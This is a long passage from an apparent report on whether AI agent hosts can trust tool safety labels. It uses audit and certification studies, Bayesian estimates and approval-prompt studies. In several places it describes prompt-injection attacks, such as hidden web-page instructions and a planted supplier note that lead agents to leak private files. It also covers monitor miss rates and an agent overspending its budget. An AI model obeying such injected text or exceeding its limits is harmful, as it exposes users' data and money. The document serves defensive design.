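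### Factories that hired their own auditors

If nobody else has the information, an auditor has to collect it. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required yearly environmental audits of factories with a high potential to pollute. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

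The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years and could take on at most 15 plants a year. No audit firm could stay with a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. Despite these rules, *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factories all said the system produced unreliable information.

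Audit prices also suggest that many auditors weren't taking all the readings they reported. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. Plants that disclosed what they had paid reported an average of 24,000 rupees. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in their sample, cost about 40,000 rupees.

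The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 the researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed system for two years, while the other 240 kept the existing one.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
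| Fee per audit | 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Rechecks | None that affected the auditor | A random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Staff from engineering colleges did the rechecks, which Duflo and colleagues call backchecks. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. These colleges were not allowed to audit plants of this class, so they weren't competing with the auditors for work.

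In the second year, the researchers ranked auditors by how far their readings differed from the rechecks. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the more accurate half 52,500. The average remained 45,000, so the bonus did not raise total pay.

### What the rechecks found

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the ordinary system, whose auditors had no warning. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported with what an independent team measured soon afterwards. These are the results for all pollutants together, with the figures for the reformed system calculated from the study's estimates:

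| Readings within the legal limit | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 84.5% | about 67% |
| According to the recheck | 55.7% | about 61.5% |
| Difference, or false compliance | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The reform therefore removed about 80% of the false compliance. The 28.8 points are a net figure, because an auditor can also report a violation that the recheck doesn't find, and pollution can change between two visits. Such differences should go in both directions, but the auditors' errors mostly favored their clients.

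The readings for airborne particles are especially hard to explain as honest mistakes. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the rechecks found that 59% did. Auditors also placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, where the rechecks found only 19%. A reading in that range passes without looking suspiciously low. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, apparently because making up a passing reading cost less than taking a real one.

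Auditors in the reformed system still invented some readings. They put 39% of plants in that band, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

As in Denmark, honest reporting depended more on circumstances than on character. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in 2010. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' reports under the two systems and found that a firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the reformed rules. Better auditors joining the reformed system can't explain the difference, and neither can better equipment or training, which a firm would have used for all its clients.

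### Cleaner factories, but only some of them

The researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants between April and July 2011, about six months after the last audits. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower in the reformed group. For one common measure of organic pollution in wastewater, a standard deviation was 203 milligrams per liter, so a fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per liter, which is more than the legal limit of 30.

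This result is less secure than the one on false reports. It depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the ordinary group, and it shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping them because those plants had long records of violations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

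The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed either, rising by a statistically insignificant 2.7 percentage points. Only the worst polluters cleaned up, probably because the regulator rarely imposed severe penalties for smaller violations. When its own inspectors found a plant over the limit by a factor of less than 1.5, the regulator threatened closure or disconnected the plant's utilities in under 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit. Accurate audits therefore changed behavior mainly where a bad result had consequences.

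Plants could also avoid scrutiny by not submitting an audit report, just as tool developers can by omitting labels. Under both systems, roughly 30% of plants failed to submit a report in a typical year, although the law allowed the regulator to close them for it. Some had good reasons, such as a change of products, but there are signs that especially dirty plants in the ordinary group were also among those that didn't report.

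The 2011 survey followed the plants for only half a year, so it doesn't show whether the gains lasted longer. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could fade, for example if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with auditors. They tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution controls, and its benefit at $7,300, but the benefit figure depends on strong assumptions about the harm that pollution does.

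### Why the four changes can't be separated

Every plant in the reformed group got the whole package, so comparing the groups shows the combined effect but not the effect of each part. To separate those effects, the researchers would have needed a group of plants for each part, and 473 plants were too few.

There was also a reason not to try. Each change closes a loophole that would weaken the others:

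- Higher fees alone would probably not have bought honesty, since an auditor could keep the extra money, or pass some of it back to the plant, and go on inventing readings.
- Rechecks would have had less effect if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would have continued to bring in clients.
- Random assignment would have achieved little at the old price, which didn't cover the cost of taking the samples.

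The timing of the bonus gives some evidence of its effect. Reported pollution in the reformed group fell through the first year, which is consistent with plants getting cleaner. It then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, while reports in the ordinary group did not jump. Real pollution is unlikely to have risen so abruptly in only one group, so the bonus probably made auditors more truthful. But the researchers did not randomize the bonus's introduction, and anything else that changed for that group at the same time could have caused the jump.

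The evidence that the rechecks helped is more tentative. Auditors of ordinary plants became more accurate after a surprise recheck at one of their clients, presumably because they realized it could happen again. Auditors under the reformed system, who had been subject to rechecks for almost two years, did not become more accurate after one.

### A privacy seal that attracted the wrong websites

TRUSTe's seals worked much like the ordinary system in Gujarat. A website applied for a seal, paid up to $7,999 a year for it and displayed it on pages such as registration forms to reassure visitors. TRUSTe earned the fee only if it approved the site. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) endorsed seals of this kind as an alternative to comprehensive privacy regulation.

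Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether the seal told visitors anything. A seal is informative only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In symbols, with s for having the seal and t for being trustworthy, this means

P(s | t) > P(s | not t).

If a certifier barely checks applicants, the inequality can fail, because an untrustworthy site has more to gain from certification than a site people already trust. Economists call this adverse selection.

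Edelman judged which sites were trustworthy using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software entered a different email address in each web form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also installed programs from the sites on isolated virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Finally, it checked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites. Edelman matched these ratings with TRUSTe's member list for about half a million of the most visited sites.

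| | Rated trustworthy | Rated untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Of the trustworthy sites, 0.17% had the seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. Tool labels do better on this comparison, since safe labels are more common on harmless tools than on destructive ones.

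The seal was still associated with lower trustworthiness when Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or had email forms, and when he adjusted for a site's popularity and type. He made the first comparison because certified sites might have been larger and more complicated, giving automated tests more chances to find a fault. The gap looks smaller in a wider group that includes sites outside the half million, where 3.4% of all 1,554 sites that had the seal in January 2006 were rated untrustworthy.

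That share had been zero among the few dozen members of 1998 and about 1.8% in early 2000. Reputable companies had joined first, and later applicants could benefit from the reputation those companies had given the seal. But Edelman had no ratings from earlier years and had to assume that sites rated badly in 2006 had always been bad.

A larger limitation is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe judged different things. TRUSTe mainly required sites to disclose their privacy practices and follow them. A site could bombard its users with email and still comply, so a bad SiteAdvisor rating doesn't prove that TRUSTe broke its own rules by certifying the site. Edelman argued that ordinary visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct, much as readers may misunderstand the security badge on Google's Data Safety section. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which the study discloses.

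### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe (2006) responded on its blog to an early version of the study. It called its process rigorous and said that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every approved site had to change something before approval. It described SiteAdvisor as a useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy. It argued that both systems made mistakes and that, as an accreditation program, "TRUSTe will err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy".

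That admission matters more than the 12%. The rejection rate can't show how many bad sites were approved, and a certifier that leans toward approval will err by approving them. Those errors benefit its paying clients but do the most harm to people who rely on its seal.

TRUSTe also responded about four sites that Edelman had singled out as certified. It said that two, the advertising-software maker Direct Revenue and the "free gift" site Maxmoolah, had left the program. A third, FunWebProducts, had never held a seal and was on the member list because of a database error. The fourth, Webhancer, made tracking software that sometimes got onto people's computers without their consent. It was still certified, but TRUSTe would require it to submit that software to a new, separate program. Edelman (2006) accepted that the first two no longer had seals, but the study had used the January 2006 member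 list. Correcting the database error would remove one site from the 50 and would not change the result.

The two sides also disagreed about enforcement. According to Edelman, TRUSTe had revoked only two seals in ten years and had concluded that none of 3,416 complaints since January 2003 required a site to change anything. TRUSTe said that complaints had led to severe sanctions, and named Gratis Internet, which it had publicly expelled before New York's attorney general sued the company. But according to Edelman, TRUSTe had investigated Gratis after complaints in 2004 and cleared it, and the lawsuit later revealed that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users against its own privacy policy. Both accounts can be true, and if they are, TRUSTe did act against Gratis, but late.

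A competing seal shows that a certifier paid by its clients can do better. BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, charged up to $7,000 a year for its privacy seal, but it examined applicants more closely and required them to belong to a local bureau with a satisfactory complaints record. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample, or 1%, were untrustworthy. With so few failures, the difference from uncertified sites could be due to chance. This care also made certification slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy seals and had a backlog of applications, and it later closed the program to new applicants.

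### The reviews that did not happen

TRUSTe told the public that it reviewed every certified company once a year. In November 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also accused TRUSTe of letting clients keep describing it as a nonprofit after it became a for-profit company in 2008.

TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, replied that the skipped reviews made up less than 10% of the total. *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC* (Privacy Laws & Business, 2014) reports his explanation that over 90% of long-term clients had two-year contracts and that TRUSTe reviewed them at renewal, so most of the affected companies had a review every other year. The lapse was therefore smaller than the figure of 1,000 suggests, but visitors still relied on checks up to a year older than TRUSTe had promised, and a site could change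 its practices unnoticed in that time.

TRUSTe settled for $200,000 and agreed to give the FTC a sworn statement each year, according to the law firm Hunton. Associated Press' *Feds say Web privacy firm deceived consumers* (2014) explains that the company also had to report annually on how it checked sites and apps that collect data from young children, and that further violations could bring civil penalties. The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, prohibits TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process.

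The payment comes to less than $200 per skipped review, which is small compared with annual fees that could run to thousands of dollars. The missed reviews also spanned seven years, and visitors to the certified sites could not have noticed. An auditor's promise to carry out checks is also a self-declaration, and for most of that time nobody verified this one.

### How strong the case is for each safeguard

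Checking declarations against information from someone other than the declarer has the clearest support. In Denmark, this almost eliminated tax evasion without audit visits, and it covered every declaration rather than a sample.

The best evidence for independent assignment, payment that doesn't depend on the verdict, and rechecks is the Gujarat package, which supports the three only in combination. It doesn't show how much each contributes, so there is no basis for expecting a third of the benefit from adopting only the cheapest.

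Whether a company pays for its own audit seems to matter less than whether paying gives it control over the audit. Energy Star manufacturers, for example, pay for retests but can't choose the unit tested, and few models other than lighting fail. In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves, but a permanent scheme could collect the same fee from every plant. Each plant would still pay for its audit but couldn't reward a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one.

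Rechecks are efficient because they test the auditor, who writes many reports, rather than each declarer separately. If an auditor invents ten readings and each has a 20% chance of being rechecked, the chance that at least one is rechecked is about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A single mismatch may only mean that pollution changed between the two visits, which is why the Gujarat bonus depended on an auditor's average error. An auditor who invents just one reading for a favored client still has an 80% chance of escaping a recheck, so rechecks are much better at exposing habitual false reporting than a single bribe.

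## How much weight an agent should give a label

Almost no one audits tool annotations the way the Gujarat experiment audited factories, so a host has to decide how much to rely on unchecked labels. MCP's designers argued about this before adopting the annotations and have not fully settled it.

### Hint or contract

Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's inventors, thought the information in a flag would be very useful if it were reliable, but he asked what a host could do with a flag it cannot trust. Basil Hosmer went further in the same discussion, writing that "Clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers". He applied this even to a tool's display title, but especially to labels that describe how the tool operates.

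The specification left the decision to each host. The maintainers were more definite in March 2026, when they wrote on the Model Context Protocol blog that a host can feed annotations into a policy engine, a program that applies rules such as "no destructive tools without approval". They said the labels don't have to be perfect if the engine also checks other evidence, but a host that needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out should use a sandbox or network controls.

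The maintainers distinguish hints from contracts. A hint is useful even if some servers get it wrong, but a label that is useful only when true is a contract, and they want the authorization system or the software running the tool to enforce it. Hosts mainly use `readOnlyHint` to skip a confirmation dialog, which is safe only if the label is true, so by this test they are using a hint as a contract.

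Hosmer's rule avoids this problem, and no tool author can game it, but it also discards warnings. This does no harm in a host that follows MCP's defaults, because such a host already treats an unlabeled tool as destructive. Most open-source hosts, however, run unlabeled tools without asking. In those hosts, ignoring `destructiveHint: true` means losing the only sign that the tool is dangerous.

### When asking is worth the interruption

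A host should ask the user before a call when

p × L > c,

where p is the probability of harm given the tool's label, L is the loss if the harm occurs, and c is the cost of asking. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, found that people took a median of 16 seconds to answer an ordinary approval prompt, which gives a rough value for c. If losing a file would cost the user two hours of work, or 7,200 seconds, asking is worthwhile once p exceeds 16/7,200, or about 0.2%. If the user could restore the file from a backup in ten minutes, the threshold rises to about 2.7%.

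The label affects only p. To estimate p for a tool labeled safe, the host first needs the chance that such a tool is destructive, which follows from Bayes' rule:

P(destructive | labeled safe) = ba / (ba + (1 − b)s).

Suppose that 21% of all tools are destructive (b), that 5.4% of destructive tools carry a safe label (a), and that 17.4% of harmless tools carry one (s). Of 1,000 tools, 210 are destructive, and about 11 of those are labeled safe. The other 790 are harmless, and about 137 of those are labeled safe. So about 8% of the roughly 149 tools labeled safe are destructive.

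| Share of destructive tools labeled safe (a) | Chance that a tool labeled safe is destructive |
|---|---|
| 5.4% | 8% |
| 10.6% | 14% |
| 50% | 43% |

In the last row, the safe label is worse than no label. A host that knew nothing about a tool would put the chance that it is destructive at 21%, and seeing the safe label should raise that to 43%. The label is reassuring only if a is smaller than s, so with these figures it stops being reassuring once 17.4% of destructive tools carry it.

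These results are only illustrative, because the 50% is hypothetical and the other inputs come from different subsamples of the study by Yao and colleagues. Unlike the 21%, the 5.4% and 17.4% cover only risky-looking tools, so the results are probably too high. The earlier estimate based on the registry census, where safe labels are more common, was about 6% instead of 14%.

A destructive tool also does no harm when it deletes what the user wanted deleted. If one call in 20 to such a tool does something unwanted, and a "safe" label has an 8% chance of being wrong, p is just under 0.4%. For the file worth two hours of work, the expected loss is then about 27 seconds, so the host should still ask. With the backup, the expected loss is about 2 seconds, so the host should go ahead. This lower estimate doesn't apply to a malicious tool, which may do harm on any call.

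### Why warnings need less support than safety claims

An author who sets `destructiveHint: true` gains nothing from it in most hosts, and in others the tool may trigger more prompts. Courts have long treated statements against the speaker's own interest as more credible. US evidence rules generally exclude out-of-court statements but make an exception for these. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court explained that even people who are not especially honest tend not to incriminate themselves unless they believe what they are saying.

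The Court read the exception narrowly, to cover the damaging statements themselves but not the other things a person says alongside them. The same limit makes sense for tools. An accurate warning on `delete_file` is little evidence that the read-only label on the same server's `search_files` is true, because a dishonest author could add the warning to make the server look careful.

Political scientists have a similar argument about advisers. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) builds on Calvert's 1985 model, in which a biased adviser can be more useful than a neutral one. If an adviser who nearly always favors military action recommends against it, the leader learns that something is seriously wrong with the plan. The leader learns much less from the adviser's usual recommendation.

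Voters seem to reason this way. *Media Bias and Influence* (Knight and Chiang, 2008) found that a newspaper's endorsement of a Democrat influenced voters less if the newspaper leaned left than if it was neutral or leaned right. Likewise, an endorsement of a Republican had less influence if the newspaper leaned right. This shows that people discount self-serving messages, but not that the surprising endorsements were better advice.

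False warnings also do less harm than false claims of safety, so a host can accept a warning from anyone, even though some will be wrong. Some Android developers declared every kind of data to avoid trouble with Google, and tool authors might likewise label every tool destructive to avoid blame.

A claim of safety needs support from something other than the label. For example, the server's operator might be a company that would lose customers over a false label, or an auditor might have tested the tool. The host can also restrict the tool so that it can't do damage even if the label is false.

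### How automatic approval makes labels less reliable

Few hosts acted on annotations when Yao and colleagues measured the 5.4%, so developers had little to gain from falsely labeling a tool safe. If every host automatically approved tools labeled safe, false labels would probably become more common, much as Internet Explorer's cookie filter encouraged websites to publish false P3P codes.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyze the problem mathematically. A decision-maker sees a number x about each person, such as a credit score, and wants to match a decision Y to the person's true quality η. The rule is

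Y = βx + β₀,

where β measures how strongly the decision depends on the data. People who know the rule inflate their number to

x = η + mβγ,

where m measures how easy the data is to manipulate and γ is the person's own ability or willingness to do so. If everyone inflated by the same amount, the decision-maker could simply subtract it. But γ varies, so a high x may indicate either high quality or a talent for gaming the system, and a larger β makes the two harder to tell apart.

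In Frankel and Kartik's example, a naive decision-maker sets β = 1, which was right before anyone had a reason to cheat. Once people respond, the decision-maker might keep adjusting β until it fits the data that the rule produces, say at 0.7. Frankel and Kartik prove that an even lower value, such as 0.6, gives more accurate decisions. At 0.7 the rule already fits the data as well as it can, so a small reduction in β barely worsens the fit but reduces gaming in proportion to its size. The decision-maker has to commit to the lower value, because the less distorted data will then seem to justify a higher one, perhaps 0.75.

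The principle carries over to tool labels, though the exact numbers don't, because a tool label is either true or false. Hosts should rely on safe labels somewhat less than the labels' current accuracy seems to justify. For example, a host could still ask the user about a tool's first call and use a safe label only to decide whether to show an "always allow" button, as OpenAI did with Actions in 2023.

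Competition makes this restraint difficult. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank puts itself at a disadvantage if it underuses credit scores when its competitors don't. A host that shows more prompts than its rivals may likewise lose users, while all hosts share the benefit of more honest labels.

### Prompts that nobody reads

The decision rule above assumes that a user who is asked will stop a harmful call. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that casts doubt on this. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks with Claude Code. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) rejected. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

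If users catch a share q of harmful calls, asking is worthwhile only when

q × p × L > c.

At q = 13.6%, a prompt is worthwhile only if the expected loss is more than seven times the time it takes to ask. In the example of the unprotected file, a prompt would take 16 seconds and reduce the expected loss by less than 4 seconds. A prompt is therefore a poor way to prevent the loss, but that doesn't make the call safe, so the host needs another safeguard.

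Anthropic published the experiment to support replacing most prompts with an automatic check. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. In normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but most of those commands are probably harmless. However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

Other evidence also suggests that attention fades. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes to the same projects declined over the period. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the increase, but the drop in comments suggests reviewers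 were also looking less closely.

Many users stop the prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a small study of consent in MCP, 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read the prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for instance, looks routine but doesn't show what the script does.

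Letting people set rules in advance may not help much. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day in which it sometimes exceeded its instructions. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This group blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than people who had to approve every action. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, participants had personally approved 133.

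Better prompts do seem to help. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers a mixture of safe and unsafe requests, with each person seeing one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
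| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, but the overall improvement is large. The fullest prompts take about twice as long to answer as the shortest one, so they are practical only if the host asks less often. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could undo the action, with stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse.

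The best argument for giving safe labels some weight is that users tire of prompts. With the inputs from the Bayes example, about 77% of the tools without a safe label are harmless, so if a host prompts for all of them, users learn that prompts rarely matter. Skipping the prompt for tools with well-supported safe labels leaves users more attention for the remaining prompts.

Hosts can also have an AI model review each action. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It examines the command itself, so a false label won't necessarily mislead it. Anthropic made the check the default for most Claude Code plans in August 2026 and announced in October that it would do the same for most Claude apps. Even after Anthropic strengthened the check, it missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Anthropic still recommends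 that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### When harmless calls add up to harm

Some of the worst outcomes can happen without any false label, as in the earlier example of an agent that can search emails and post to the web. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, encounters untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world.

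*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes a case reported by security researchers at Snyk Labs. An agent had access to one server that fetched web pages and another that converted files to Markdown, a simple text format. Hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent read a private file through the second server and send its contents to the attacker through the first. Both tools could accurately be labeled `readOnlyHint: true`, since neither needs to change anything on the user's computer. A host that automatically approved read-only tools would allow the theft without asking the user.

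Hossain and colleagues give an example in which even the recipient is legitimate. A user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

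Hossain and colleagues built a monitor to catch such cases by recording which sources each file came from. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When they used it to block actions, the share of test runs with an unsafe effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent, and that agent completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks.

A simpler host could track what the agent reads during a session and, once that includes both private data and outside content, require approval for any tool that might send data out. `openWorldHint` can help if the host treats `true` or a missing value as a warning but does not let an unfamiliar server exempt a tool by setting the hint to `false`. No current annotation identifies tools that read private data, though the Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists a draft proposal for labels on trust and sensitivity.

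Combinations can also cause harm without an attacker. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, for a total of €1,600. The agent can cancel the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. Labels on the two tools could not have prevented this, because the limit applied to the combined price of the bookings.

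### Controls that need no label

A host can reduce its dependence on labels by limiting what a tool can do. If the user gives a database server a read-only password, the database will reject a deletion regardless of the tool's label or code. Such a password should have stopped the commands that got around the faulty safeguard in Anthropic's PostgreSQL server. The Model Context Protocol specification also lets a server list only the tools that the user's credentials permit. But the server produces that list itself, so the protection has to come from a service that the tool's author doesn't control.

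A dry run shows the user what a call would do before it is made. A deletion tool might list the files it would remove, or a booking tool might quote a price or hold a seat for an hour. Trofimov and Novikov note that MCP's annotations can't indicate that a tool offers any of these, so a host has to check each tool separately. Some tools also let the AI model turn off the dry run by changing an input, so the host should require it. A dry run protects against mistakes but not against a dishonest server, which could delete files it didn't list.

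Backups reduce the loss from a harmful call but don't make one less likely. They work even if the label is false and the user approves the wrong call, as long as the tool can't reach the backup. But a backup can't recall an email or keep leaked data secret. Canceling an action doesn't always undo its effects either. In another example from Trofimov and Novikov, a supplier acts on an offer before the agent withdraws it, and the withdrawal doesn't reverse what the supplier has done.

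These controls take work to set up. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Labels appeal to hosts because they take almost no effort to use. It makes sense to set up the controls for tools that could do serious damage and to rely more on labels where a mistake would do little harm.

The table below applies this reasoning to single calls. "Ask" can mean prompting the user or, where prompts would be too frequent, automatically reviewing the action itself. Once the agent has read untrusted content, the host should also ask before any call that could send out private data, whatever the tool's label.

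| Who supplies the tool | Labeled read-only | Labeled non-destructive | No label | Labeled destructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The host's maker or the user's own organization | Run it | Run it if the user could undo the change; otherwise ask | Ask, and get the author to add a label | Ask, and show what the call will change |
| A known company with customers or a directory listing to lose | Ask on first use, then run it if a mistake would be cheap | Ask, unless a backup or dry run limits the damage | Ask | Ask, and use a dry run if there is one |
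| An unknown author | Ignore the label; use a sandbox or restricted credentials, and ask | Ignore the label; use a sandbox or restricted credentials, and ask | Use a sandbox or restricted credentials, and ask | Believe the warning; ask, and refuse if no user is present |

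## What auditing tool annotations would require

A host has no good reason to believe a read-only label from an unknown author, but an audit could provide a reason. The auditor would restate the label as a claim about one version of the tool that a test could disprove, read the code, run the tool on test data and keep checking the tool while it is in use. Researchers have built software for most of these steps, mainly to find security flaws rather than false annotations.

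### Testing a read-only label

Consider `search_notes`, a tool for searching a user's notes that its author has labeled `readOnlyHint: true`. Under MCP's definition, the tool must leave its environment unchanged, but almost every program changes something. A search might add a line to a log, or save its results so that the next search runs faster. The auditor therefore has to decide in advance which changes to allow. Each annotation then becomes a claim that a single observation can disprove:

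| Label | Claim to test | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint: true` | A call changes nothing except the server's own log and cache | An edited note or a new file |
| `destructiveHint: false` | A call may add things but leaves existing ones as they were | A missing or overwritten note |
| `idempotentHint: true` | Making the same call twice has the same effect as making it once | A duplicate note |
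| `openWorldHint: false` | The tool contacts only a listed set of addresses | A connection to any other address |

Without such a list, people can agree about what a tool does and still disagree about its label. *Understanding the rejecting conditions on a ChatGPT App*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, is about a tool that generates a checkout link. OpenAI had rejected the app twice, partly over its annotations. Another forum member thought the tool should count as read-only because it creates or changes no data. But if the payment company stores a new order for every link, the tool does create data.

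Next, the auditor records exactly which software the audit covers. The auditor can do this with two hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if even one character of the data they cover changes. One covers the installed package and its dependencies, and the other covers the tool list, including descriptions and annotations. The host recomputes both hashes before relying on the audit and treats the tool as unaudited if either has changed.

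The auditor then compares the claim with the code. DCIChecker, which Shi and colleagues built to compare tool descriptions with code, collects the function that handles a call, the helper functions up to three steps away, and sensitive operations such as network requests. An AI model then checks the description against all of this. An auditor could have the model check the read-only claim instead. That should catch tools like one in their study, which was described as running database queries "safely" but ran any command it received and saved the changes.

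The auditor reads the code and also runs the tool, because reading alone can miss problems like the faulty safeguard in Anthropic's PostgreSQL server. For `search_notes`, the auditor fills a disposable account with invented notes, calls the tool many times, and compares the account before and after. Some inputs should be odd, such as a search term containing a database command.

*My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in Anthropic's server for Git, a system that tracks changes to code. An agent could use one tool to add a file from outside the project and another to display its contents. An auditor who tried only files inside the project would have missed the flaw.

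Existing test software would need some changes. *MCP-SandboxScan* plants fake secrets in files and settings and checks whether a tool returns them, but it skips tools whose names or descriptions suggest that they delete or write data. An audit of read-only labels should test those tools too, which is safe if all the data is disposable.

Huang and colleagues ran each attack with and without a sandbox and checked that the tool still worked normally inside it. They confirmed 150 flaws that the sandbox blocked without breaking the tool. An auditor could likewise run `search_notes` with permission to read the notes but not to change them. If searches still work, the host can keep the restriction, and the notes are safe from changes even if the label is false. If searches fail, the tool was trying to write something, though perhaps only a cache. For tools on the user's own computer, enforcing a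 read-only label this way may take less work than auditing it.

Because a tool may behave well only during a test, the host should also keep checking for changed files during normal use and report any mismatch with the tool's annotations to the auditor, without sending the files themselves. This monitoring covers inputs the auditor never thought of. Some security monitors also intervene when a tool violates a policy, according to *AgentBound* (2025).

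### When the server's code is hidden

If `search_notes` runs on its owner's machine, the auditor can hash the tool list and call the tool, but can't read the running code or run it in a sandbox. Published source code is only a partial substitute. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) warns that a live server may differ substantially from its registry entry, for example because the operator runs a different version.

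What the auditor can still learn depends on who holds the data. If the notes are in a Google Drive account and another company runs the server, the auditor can check Drive directly for changes. If the same company stores the notes and runs the server, the auditor sees only what that company chooses to show. A missing note would disprove the read-only label, but even if no note is missing, the server may have changed something the auditor can't see.

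Remote servers can also disappear soon after an audit. Padilla confirmed 464 live servers on the open internet in one round of tests, and 41.6% of them were gone three days later. Afsar reports that the share of remote-only servers in the official registry rose from 42.6% on July 14, 2026 to 49.7% on August 22.

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a system in which a server publishes a signed statement of how sensitive the data it handles may be. Before the first call, the host checks that the signature comes from a key it trusts. An auditor could sign annotations in the same way and include the hashes and the date of the audit. The signature would prove that the auditor issued the statement and that nobody had altered it, but the server's code would still be hidden, so the host couldn't confirm that the server still runs the software the auditor tested. Because software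 changes so often, audited labels would also need a way to revoke individual statements, which Metere lists as future work.

Another part of Metere's system doesn't need the server's cooperation. The host blocks any tool that isn't on an approved list. Metere uses this with Google's Gmail server, which publishes no signed statement. The list lets the agent search messages and draft replies. It doesn't stop a server from misusing the approved tools.

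### How accurate the checkers are

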